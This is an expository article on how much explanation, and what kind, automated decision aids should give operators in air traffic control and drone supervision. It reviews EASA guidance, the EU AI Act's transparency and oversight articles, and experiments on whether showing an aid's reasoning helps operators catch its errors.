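Management by exception makes an otherwise impossible job easy if the operator can resolve each problem in a minute. But an operator who has not seen any of a drone's flight may need two more minutes to find out what it was doing. The average wait then rises to over 13 minutes, which is too long for the arrangement to work.

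It is also optimistic to assume that exceptions arrive at random, because a storm could produce six at once. Even at a minute each, the last drone would wait five minutes. A display for many machines therefore has to leave out most routine detail but still keep the operator informed enough to start on an exception quickly. A small, constant summary of each drone might do this, but a fifteen-second explanation of every change would not.

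### Advice in the operator's own style

Another argument for showing less is that familiar advice needs little explanation. If a controller would have turned the slower aircraft behind the faster one, and the aid recommends that, the controller can recognise the solution without reading a justification. The FAA chapter makes a similar point when it recommends support consistent with users' own strategies and expectations. Researchers have tested whether controllers are more likely to accept advice that matches their own solutions, but greater acceptance would not show that they can safely do without the reasons.

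Familiar advice can still be wrong. The aid might recommend the controller's favourite turn because it has the wrong speed for one of the aircraft, and the controller would see nothing unusual and have no reason to check further. Advice that matches an operator's usual strategy can also repeat the operator's own mistakes. The display could reasonably omit why the aid recommends a familiar strategy, but the operator still needs to see the facts that determine whether the turn is safe.

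### When showing less is reasonable

Whether a decision is worth showing for checking depends on four quantities. Let *c* be the cost of the operator's check, *p* the probability that the aid is wrong, *d* the probability that the operator would catch and correct the error, and *L* the loss if nobody does. With *c* and *L* in the same units, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking a decision takes 10 seconds, the aid is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and the operator would catch half of its errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, of the operator's time.

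The case for showing less is therefore most plausible when the aid is very reliable, its errors do little harm, or the operator could do nothing about them. The National Research Council gives the example of automatically handing an aircraft over to the next controller, which is predictable and carries relatively little risk. An instruction to turn is less predictable and riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, and an error could cause a collision. According to both the Council and the FAA chapter, automation should do no more than suggest an action when uncertainty and risk are higher.

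Pilots seem to make a similar distinction. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. They moved towards management by exception when a task was less critical, but also when time was short or workload was high. Lower criticality is a good reason to delegate. The shift under time pressure and high workload shows that pilots want relief when they are busy, which is also when they would find it hardest to take over. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

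In practice, designers often don't know *p*. The National Research Council warns that a reliability figure such as 0.997 is an estimate with large uncertainty, and that analysts cannot predict every kind of failure. It gives the example of a construction worker who cut power to New York's radar approach control facility with a backhoe. Even if 0.997 were exactly right, an aid that made 1,000 decisions a day would get about three wrong.

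The inequality also treats each check as separate, which is the weakest point in the argument for showing less. Operators follow routine decisions partly to stay able to judge unusual ones. According to the FAA chapter, people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and constant high reliability may make them less vigilant. Hiding routine decisions because operators rarely catch errors could therefore lower *d* over time, and operators would then catch even fewer.

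This matters much less if nobody ever has to take over, as with stability control in a car, and less if the machine can fail safely and wait. McDaniel wants an automated function, when it fails, to prompt the pilot and hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot takes control. The display for a drone that can hover while its operator catches up can show less than one used when two airliners are four minutes from a collision.

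## The case for choosing the kind and timing of information

Two displays can contain the same information and still demand very different amounts of work from operators. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, compared two such displays, the full solution-space diagram and the simplified version that makes controllers scroll through the speeds. A designer who considers only how much a display shows will miss this difference, and may also miss whether the information is relevant to the operator's decision and arrives in time to be useful.

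Some researchers therefore think designers should start from what the operator has to decide, then choose the information that could change that decision and the best time to show it, rather than judge a display by how much it shows.

### The traffic, the reasoning and the outside world

One way to sort the information, which Westin adopts, comes from Brown's work on computer tutors. Brown wanted users to understand the subject the system is working on (domain transparency), how the system reasons (internal transparency), and how the system and its user connect to the real world (embedding transparency).

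For the two converging aircraft, domain transparency means the controller can see where they are, how they are moving and which headings would bring them too close. The solution-space diagram shows much of this. A controller could use it to notice that the advised turn leads towards a third aircraft.

Internal transparency concerns how the aid picked the turn. Westin doesn't think this requires a full description of the algorithm, which would be impractical. For example, an aid might try turns in five-degree steps, give priority to passing behind other traffic, and recommend the smallest turn that leaves at least five nautical miles of separation. A controller who knows this rule can predict that the recommended turns will often leave little more than five miles.

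Embedding transparency is easier to overlook. The aid predicts a separation of 5.2 miles if the pilot turns at once. But the aircraft are closing at 636 knots, or about 1.8 miles every 10 seconds. Starting the turn 10 seconds late reduces the separation to slightly less than 5 miles, and starting it 20 seconds late reduces it to about 4.8. A controller could study both the traffic and the aid's rule without discovering that the prediction depends on an immediate turn.

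Each kind of information exposes a different mistake, so a large amount of one can't make up for a lack of another. This is probably the best argument against measuring transparency by amount. But Brown's scheme doesn't settle how much of each kind to show. A student uses a tutoring system to understand something, whereas a controller uses a decision aid to keep aircraft apart and may need to understand much less.

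### Why, how and at what cost

Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests products or films, sort explanations differently. According to Westin, they distinguish explanations of why a recommendation is good, how the system arrived at it, and what trade-offs it involves. For the 15-degree turn, these might be:

- **Why:** The turn takes A behind B and leaves 5.2 miles between them.
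- **How:** This is the smallest turn, in five-degree steps, that keeps A at least five miles from all traffic.
- **Trade-off:** A 24-degree turn would leave 8.3 miles, but would add about five miles to A's route instead of two.

The route lengths assume that A holds its new heading for four minutes and then returns to its route at the same angle.

All three take about the same time to read, but they help with different decisions. The "why" is enough for a controller who only wants to know whether the predicted separation is legal. A controller who suspects the aid has a fault would learn more from the "how", which describes a rule to check the advice against. Only the trade-off helps a controller who likes to keep eight miles between aircraft act on that preference.

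The "why" explanation also gives only reasons in favour of the advisory. Westin, Borst and Hilburn warn that a well-designed explanation can increase trust and acceptance while hiding the automation's errors. Hidden errors matter more in advice about aircraft than in advice about films, and Westin notes that most research on recommender systems has involved low-risk decisions. Air traffic aids have typically offered a text list of solutions to accept or reject, with no justification.

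### Moving information to a quieter time

Even a well-chosen explanation can arrive when nobody has time to read it. Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to automation, built an argument on this point in 2018. Like advocates of showing less, he points out that studying the automation's reasons uses up some of the time it was meant to save. Operators are also often least able to receive information when they most need it. In an emergency, they may have no attention to spare, and on a deep-space mission or when an enemy is jamming communications, the information may not arrive at all.

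Miller's solution is to provide part of the information before or after the task, which he calls "displaced transparency". Human supervisors already do this when they agree on goals and methods with subordinates beforehand, leave them to work, and review the results later. Miller cites evidence that high-performing teams often communicate less during a task than weaker teams. He thinks this is partly because they have trained and planned together, so they already know what their colleagues are likely to do and why.

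In his example, a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission is to spend an hour travelling to the search area and another hour searching. If it has found a target by then, it will watch the target for an hour. Otherwise, it will head for its exit point. Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor can work out without receiving any messages what the vehicle is doing, why, and what it will do next. These are the three levels in Chen and colleagues' model.

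The plan also makes later messages more useful. If the vehicle reports after two hours that it is monitoring, the supervisor can infer that it found a target. If it reports a fuel leak, the supervisor can estimate how far it is from home and will expect it to abandon the target.

To explain why this works, Miller draws on research by Kambhampati and colleagues on robots that explain their plans. They criticise explanations that just recite the machine's reasoning in its own terms, which they call "soliloquy". People already understand a task in their own way, so an explanation only needs to cover the points where their understanding differs from the machine's. A controller who knows the aid's rule and sees the same traffic would expect the 15-degree right turn. If the aid advised a left turn instead, the controller would need to know what ruled out the right turn, but not how the aid plans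 routes in general.

Reviewing a task afterward prepares people for the next one. Miller cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli of 46 samples and 2,136 people, which found that debriefing improved effectiveness by about 25% compared with control groups. But those people were reviewing work they had done with other people, and it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to an operator reviewing a machine's decisions.

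Miller had not yet tested his proposal. He suggested an experiment in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms. Researchers could vary how well the person understood the robot's decisions and knew where the kits were. Miller predicted that people with a better understanding would need less time, effort and communication than others to become equally aware of the situation.

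This could save a lot of time. Suppose a controller receives 40 advisories an hour and spends 15 seconds reading the reasons for each, or ten minutes in total. After training, the controller might recognise 36 of them as routine, check those in three seconds each, and read the reasons for only the other four. That would take less than three minutes. But the controller has to pick out the right four, because an unusual conflict that looks routine would get only a three-second check.

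Some information is much easier to move than the rest. For the aircraft example, a designer might combine Miller's timing with Brown's three kinds of transparency like this:

| What the controller needs to understand | Before the shift | With the advisory | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic | Usual routes and trouble spots | Current positions, speeds and unsafe headings | A replay of the conflict |
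| The aid's reasoning | Its rule for choosing turns and its smallest margin | Any departure from the usual rule | The reasons for advice the controller found odd |
| The connection to the outside world | Where the data come from and how quickly pilots usually respond | Old data, or a pilot who has not responded | Whether the predicted separations were accurate |

The aid's reasoning is the easiest information to give operators before a shift, because the same rule applies to many advisories. Current traffic has to be shown during the shift, because nobody knows beforehand where each aircraft will be.

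### What a briefing cannot cover

Miller admits that a supervisor who relies on a plan may be wrong about what is happening if something unplanned occurs and no further information arrives. If the reconnaissance vehicle crashed after 20 minutes, the supervisor would still think at 45 minutes that it was travelling to the search area. With a plan, as with a dark cockpit panel, the supervisor can take the absence of new information as a sign that all is well.

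In Kambhampati's account, people ask for an explanation when they think their understanding differs from someone else's, so they won't ask if they wrongly think it matches. Training could make this problem worse by making operators confident in a detailed picture of an aid that no longer behaves as they learned.

Miller thinks planning together can help even with surprises, because team members learn how the others think as well as what they intend to do. This is plausible for human colleagues, who can often make sensible guesses about each other in new situations, but more doubtful for software trained on data. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully and may be sensitive to updates or changes in operating conditions. If developers can't state a rule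 for how the software behaves, instructors can't teach it, and an update may make the rules they do teach inaccurate.

A later review can't save the aircraft involved in the original mistake, but it may help with the next conflict. Miller also warns that reviews and planning can lead to groupthink or a team accepting departures from safe practice as normal.

Displaced transparency therefore works best for regular, predictable behaviour. The operator still needs a live display of current facts and a way to tell when the aid has departed from the plan or stopped working. The aid may fail to detect and report a departure, so the operator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the aid's judgement.

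### Letting the operator or the system choose

Since people and situations differ, designers could also make the level of detail adjustable. EASA's 2024 guidance describes three arrangements, in which the designer sets a default, operators choose a setting in advance, or the system adjusts the detail to the situation within limits set by the designer.

Letting operators choose how much explanation they see can help because a novice may want each step of the reasoning, while an expert may find the same explanation slow and distracting. The expert may also know that a particular type of conflict needs more care. EASA wants users to be able to request further details whatever the default setting is.

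The objection is that operators may not know what information they need. An operator with a mistaken picture of the situation has little reason to ask for the fact that would correct it. Operators may also choose out of convenience or habit, and someone who chose a short display on a quiet day might forget to change it on a busy one. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, reports an experiment with uninhabited vehicles in which choosing the level of transparency made people no more accurate than having a fixed level.

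Users' trust in a system is an especially awkward basis for deciding how much to explain. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while users who don't may ask for more. That probably describes what people want, but someone who trusts a faulty aid needs evidence of the fault more than a sceptic does. A designer who followed users' preferences could therefore give the least help to the people most likely to follow bad advice.

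An adaptive display changes what it shows without relying on the operator to recognise the need. It could shorten explanations during busy periods and expand them when there is time, as EASA suggests. But it may misclassify an event that its designers did not anticipate. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes how workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and operators can't understand what the automation is doing. A display that responded to the higher workload by cutting its explanations might remove information they needed to recover.

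A reasonable compromise would be to let operators or software adjust the explanations, but not the facts needed to check that an action is safe. For instance, the controller could hide the reasons for preferring one turn over another, but would always see the predicted separation and a warning if the position data were old.

### What European rules and guidance ask for

EASA's guidance comes closest to the view that kind and timing matter most. It sorts AI systems by how much authority they have and gives a different purpose for explanations at each level:

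| Level | Example | What explanations are for during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Highlighting nearby traffic for pilots | Nothing beyond what existing systems provide |
| 1B: assistance | Recommending a diversion | Helping the user decide |
| 2A: cooperation | Detecting and resolving air traffic conflicts | Helping the user work with the system |
| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot | Letting the user and system negotiate a solution |
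| 3A: more autonomous AI | One person managing several drones | Letting the user override the system when necessary |
| 3B: fully autonomous AI | Fully autonomous flights | None, because there is no user |

Explanations are expected to play a larger role as the system's authority grows from level 1A to 2B, which supports showing more, but no role at 3B, which supports showing less. In between, EASA tells designers to weigh the operational need for an explanation against the mental effort of reading it.

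EASA's guidance defines a relevant explanation as one that lets the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, its usual reasoning, the circumstances it considered, its trade-offs or the sources of its data. This list covers much of what Brown and the recommender researchers distinguish, but EASA leaves designers to choose from it.

EASA's advice on timing is also close to Miller's. The agency uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system in training and later use to interpret its behaviour. During operation, the right moment depends on the consequences. For example, the crew should know before an AI system lowers an aircraft's undercarriage, because this will affect how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come later. But it says users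 should be warned of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

This is guidance for developers, and EASA is still turning it into rules. EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the part of the EU AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. That part includes Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and human oversight. In June 2026 EASA released for consultation a proposed third issue of the guidance, which extends it to Level 3 systems.

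Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions on matters such as accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The article fits the kind-and-timing view best because much of this information reaches people before they use the system, and it doesn't prescribe what a screen must show with each recommendation.

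Article 14 tends to favour showing operators more as systems become more automated. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the article doesn't automatically require a fuller display for a more autonomous system, since a provider might meet part of the duty with a stop control.

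The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its original text applied Articles 13 and 14 only from August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates hold only if no postponement has become law. In aviation, the requirements take effect mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law, and through specifications that EASA is developing.

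The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer commitment to openness. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Meeting this demand doesn't necessarily mean showing pilots more during a flight. The association also wants people to be able to examine a system after a failure, and detailed records could let investigators reconstruct a decision without adding anything to the cockpit display.

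## Whether seeing the reasons leads to better decisions

Operators still have to use the information, however well designers choose and time it. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving participants aids that are sometimes wrong, often in a simulated control station for uninhabited aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. For each mission, the aid recommends a plan, usually labelled Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses Plan B.

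### The US Army experiments

Jessie Chen, who led the work on the three-level model of transparency, also worked on an early test of it, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made Plan A the wrong choice.

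*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), the DST Group review mentioned earlier, describes what each display showed. The simplest showed only the plan, such as a boat searching a particular sector. The second added the reasons, in a text box and in a graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked what was uncertain, by making some wedges see-through and adding sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

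| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The first two results columns come from the rates and increases Bhaskara reports, and the last combines them for five correct plans and three wrong ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 62.5%. Participants scored much higher with the fuller displays, and their response times and workload did not increase.

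These are the best results for transparency in this group of experiments, but each person saw only three wrong plans per display, so the rise from 67% to 81% is an average of less than half an extra rejection per person. Bhaskara also notes that the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate. Participants could take the reasons at face value and compare them with the commander's messages, which is easier than finding a mistake in the reasons.

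Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar comparison with a task in which vehicles defended a base. Participants again performed better when they saw reasons and uncertainties, without a significant rise in workload, but this time they took longer to respond. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues had warned in an earlier paper, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), that showing uncertainty might make a system less usable and less trusted.

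Adding more detail could also undo the benefit of giving reasons. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave the age of the report, they accepted more wrong suggestions again, and the number was no longer significantly lower than with no reasons. The age of a fog report is relevant, but an operator can't tell from an hour-old report whether the fog is still there. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity.

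### Checking the aid's arithmetic

Researchers in Australia, mostly at the University of Western Australia, have since run a series of experiments with a simpler task and many more missions per person. In each mission, a student chooses between two vehicles by comparing how long each would take to arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Percentages on the screen show how much each factor matters for that mission. Symbols on a map mark hazards, which count only if they lie on a vehicle's path.

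Suppose travel time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 would take 30 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 24, but a storm on vehicle 2's path adds 14 minutes, so vehicle 1 is the better choice. The aid will wrongly recommend vehicle 2 if it misses the storm or adds, say, four minutes instead of 14.

The least transparent display shows the recommendation and how the aid ranked the three factors. The most transparent one adds a bar graph showing how the aid reached its recommendation. If the aid missed the storm, vehicle 2's bar has no storm symbol. If it added the wrong number, the graph shows a 4 where the map shows a 14. The researchers also included harmless errors that leave the recommendation correct, so a student who rejects every plan with an error will sometimes be wrong.

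Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people, mostly students, on 120 missions each. Half used an aid whose advice was correct on 65% of missions, and half used one whose advice was correct on 90%. The less detailed display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and the more detailed one also showed how the aid calculated them.

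In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one. They told about half of the students how confident the aid was. In two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, students also completed a block of missions in which they could choose the display. The table compares the more detailed fixed display with the less detailed one, leaving aside confidence and choice.

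| Experiment | Participants | Aid right or reliable | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Time for correct decisions | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 65% or 90% | Up from 88% to 94% | No clear change | Down from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | Down from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 75% | Up | No clear change | Down | Down |
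| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | Up from 88% to 92% | No clear change | No clear change | Not measured separately |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Up | No clear change | Down | No clear change |

In all four experiments, people who saw more of the reasoning followed correct advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often. Gegoff and colleagues counted correct advice as followed only if participants also said correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the rise from 88% to 94% may therefore come from better judgements of that information, which was easier to check when the aid showed its reasoning.

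### A better score without more errors caught

Several of these papers conclude that transparency makes people use automation more accurately, which sounds as though they catch more mistakes. The conclusion rests partly on a measure from signal detection theory called *d′* ("d-prime"), which scores how well someone tells right advice from wrong. If *H* is the share of right advice followed and *F* is the share of wrong advice followed, then

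*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A second measure, *c*, captures the tendency to agree whatever the advice, and becomes more negative as people agree more:

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

An operator might follow 88% of an aid's correct recommendations and 35% of its incorrect ones. If a new display raised the first figure to 94% and left the second unchanged, the operator's *d′* would clearly improve, from 1.56 to 1.94, while *c* would move from −0.39 to −0.58. If the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, the operator would follow about five more correct recommendations with the new display, but would still follow seven incorrect ones.

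Tatasciore and colleagues found this pattern when they pooled six of their team's experiments, including their own two. More transparency raised *d′*, and the whole improvement came from cases where the aid's advice was right. People also agreed with the aid more overall. This is still a gain in the vehicle task, because the operator sends the worse vehicle whether they wrongly reject a plan or wrongly accept one. It would help an air traffic controller much less, because following bad advice to turn an aircraft is far more dangerous than refusing good advice.

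Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in a 2021 Australian experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

People may check an aid's advice less when the reasons for it are on the screen. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, gave participants a calculator for verifying the aid's advice but charged them each time they used it. With a more transparent aid, participants used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, since it saved effort without making accuracy worse. But it also means participants partly relied on the transparent display instead of verifying the advice. When more money was at stake,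 they verified more often and rejected more wrong advice.

The aid's reliability seems to matter too. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people with the less detailed display followed correct advice less often when the aid was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. The detailed display removed that difference, so it helped people keep using the less reliable aid when it was right. It did not help them catch the more reliable aid's rare mistakes, since they rejected 65% of that aid's wrong plans with the detailed display and 67% with the less detailed one. With the detailed display, people rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong plans.

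Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the aid's workings less closely when it was usually right. This is plausible, but they did not track where people looked, and the overall interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant for wrong advice. If they are right, this could help explain Mercado's unusually good results, because that aid was wrong in three of eight missions, which gave participants plenty of reason to stay suspicious.

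### Why the aid's confidence made little difference

An aid could warn the operator about missions on which it is more likely to be wrong. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, 67 students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched the aid's actual accuracy. The other 64 students saw no confidence information.

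Students clearly used the confidence labels. When the labels showed only moderate confidence, students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. When the labels showed high confidence, students agreed more readily with all advice, right or wrong. Overall, the group shown confidence information did no better on any measure than the group without it.

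Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft explain that the two labels appeared equally often, so the shifts in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. They may not have cancelled exactly, because most wrong advice carried the lower label. Extra suspicion of advice with that label should have caught more errors than extra trust in advice with the higher label let through. The following response rates are invented, but the numbers of right and wrong recommendations match the accuracies in the experiment.

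| Label shown | Right and wrong recommendations | Right ones followed | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 and 25 | 90% | 60% | 82.5 of 100 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 and 20 | 86% | 65% | 38.8 of 50 |
| Highly confident | 45 and 5 | 94% | 55% | 45.1 of 50 |

With the labels, the total is 83.9, just over one extra correct decision in 100. A comparison between groups of 67 and 64 people could easily miss an effect that small.

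The benefit is small because advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following if the operator knows nothing else. Rejecting all of it would be right only 40% of the time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, where low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who routinely disagreed with it usually did well. Confidence information made pilots in that experiment less likely to follow wrong advice, though some rejected low-confidence advice even when it was correct.

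More generally, let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *R* the cost of rejecting right advice and *W* the cost of following wrong advice. An operator with no other evidence should follow the advice when

*p* > *W* / (*R* + *W*)

In the vehicle task, following a bad turn is about as harmful as refusing a good one, so the threshold for following a turn is 50%, and both the 90% and 60% labels are above it. If following a bad turn were four times as harmful as refusing a good one, the threshold would be 80%. Operators should then follow turns labeled 90% and refuse those labeled 60%, so the same confidence information could be much more useful.

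Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had also hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the aid's reasons more carefully. The reasons should then have helped most when confidence was low, but the researchers found no sign of this. They suggest that showing confidence might matter more when people have other work to do. In studies where graded alarms beat simple on-or-off alarms, participants had a second task, whereas these students had only one task.

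### Letting people choose what they see

Tatasciore and colleagues thought people who asked for an explanation would value it and read it more carefully. In their first experiment, 73 students had six seconds to look at a mission and rate its difficulty before choosing a display. In the second, 88 students started with the simpler display and could add the detail at any time by clicking a button.

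Students asked for the detail less often than the researchers expected, on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for it and 12 asked every time. Students in the first experiment asked mainly on missions they found harder. They rated the missions on which they asked 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. They were hardly more likely to ask when a mistake would cost them more money.

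Choosing when to see the detailed display brought no gain in accuracy, and in the first experiment it also raised students' workload, perhaps because it added a decision to each mission. But that experiment was a poor test of choice, because the fixed detailed display did not improve *d′* there either, so students had little to gain by choosing when to see it.

In the second experiment, which was closer to the team's earlier work, students with the detailed display did no better than students with the simple one in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, those with the detailed display were faster and had a higher *d′*. This suggests that practice matters, and people may need to learn how to read an explanation before they know when one is worth requesting.

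### What the extra information costs

Most of the Australian experiments found that people made correct decisions at least as quickly when the display showed more information. Whether explanations appear to save time depends on the display used for comparison. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) included a group of students who saw no extra information. All 142 students in the study were tested both with and without recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time.

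| Extra information | Time for correct decisions | Rated workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| The aid's final scores | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| The final scores and the workings | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Students who saw the workings as well as the scores were about four seconds faster than those who saw only the scores, but students with no extra information were the fastest. A score alone is slow to check because the student has to redo the sum, while a missing storm symbol is visible almost at once. The scores-only display was the worst for both time and workload, even though it contained less than the fullest display, which fits the view that the kind of information matters more than the amount. But part of the added time may have another cause, because only the students with extra information had to judge afterwards whether it was accurate.

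The experiment also tested the explanation and the recommendation separately, whereas most studies show them together. Recommendations raised correct choices from 85% to 89%. Among students who received recommendations, those who also had extra information chose correctly more often, 91% of the time. Without recommendations, extra information made no detectable difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that extra information helped only alongside a recommendation, but the evidence for this is weak because the direct test of whether its effect differed with and without recommendations was not significant.

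Other researchers have found clearer drawbacks to showing more information. In a second experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants guiding soldiers along a route spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information. In Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, 45 participants played a fishing game modelled on the work of a US Navy patrol aircraft. They gave spoken commands to drones, which reported problems with varying amounts of detail. A drone that couldn't drop a line might report only "Error", add that the fault concerned deployment, or also explain that it had run out of spotted bait.

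More detail did not improve fishing performance or situation awareness, and participants became overwhelmed as the detail increased. Bond and colleagues also cite Helldin (2014), who found that transparency improved performance and trust but might increase workload and decision time.

The fishing drones reported on themselves and did not recommend a plan, so the game provides little evidence about whether people would catch bad advice. It does suggest that the medium matters. People can skip the parts of a graph they don't need, but a spoken report takes time even when it isn't useful, and it may compete with other conversation.

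Workload is also hard to measure with a single rating. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016) reports an experiment with a convoy-planning agent in which participants rated their workload slightly lower as they saw more of the agent's reasoning. Psychophysical measures did not match those ratings. The fullest display included ambiguous information, and participants who saw it put in more effort but also behaved more complacently. A low rating could therefore mean either that a display made checking easy or that people had stopped checking.

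### Why the pooled results disagree

Reviews of the field are more favourable to transparency than some of these individual results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. They take these as evidence that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload.

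Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (2023), part of research on transparency at the University of Toronto, reached a more cautious conclusion. Rajabiyazdi considered the existing narrative reviews inadequate and statistically combined the effects of transparency on task performance in ten studies. The result did not support the claim that transparency improves performance on average across comparable studies.

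The two conclusions are largely compatible. A narrative review can find that most results point in a favourable direction, while a meta-analysis estimates the size of the average effect and its uncertainty. Failing to establish an average benefit also does not show that there is none.

How much the studies vary makes a big difference. If *k* studies each estimate an effect with sampling variance *v*, and the true effects themselves vary from study to study with variance *τ*², the standard error of the average is roughly

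√[(*v* + *τ*²) / *k*]

Suppose ten very different experiments have an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, with *v* = 0.04 and *τ* = 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.63, so the true average could be zero. If six similar experiments have the same average and the same *v*, but *τ* is only 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, which excludes zero. These invented numbers show how a team that repeats one task can find a clear benefit when a wider collection of studies with the same average effect doesn't show one.

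The Western Australian analysis is of this narrower kind, with six experiments that used the same or very similar tasks and displays. Its results are fairly precise for those displays, but they can't establish what would happen with spoken reports or with an aid whose reasoning can't be shown in three bar graphs. The analysis includes the team's own disappointing results, which reduces the risk of counting only the successes.

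The choice of outcome can matter just as much. In these six experiments, an analyst would find a benefit by measuring only how often operators followed right advice, but not by measuring only how often they rejected wrong advice. Combining the two as "task performance" would give a result somewhere in between, depending on how often the aid was wrong. Researchers also mean different things by low transparency. For Mercado and colleagues it was a plan without reasons, whereas the less detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment already included the aid's scores. Two studies comparing "high" with "low" transparency may therefore have added almost entirely different information to the screen.

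Designers will probably find the differences between these displays more useful than the average across them. Graphics that let people compare the aid's workings with facts already on the screen have succeeded most consistently. Ambiguous details and long spoken reports have done worse.

### From students to trained operators

The Australian participants were mostly undergraduates aged about 20. They had about 20 practice missions without the aid, and the sessions lasted two to two and a half hours. Trained operators know more about their work, have stronger reasons to care about the result and may already have routines for checking an aid.

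Training could make transparency either more or less valuable. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment benefited from the detailed display only later in the session, so short experiments may underestimate what people could do with it after months of use. But an experienced operator might already know most of what the display explains. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies with experts in more realistic simulations, including ship navigation and nuclear plant control, have generally found better performance with transparency. They also advise caution where decisions are urgent, as in ship navigation. The experts in these studies, however, were often supervising or monitoring automation rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time.

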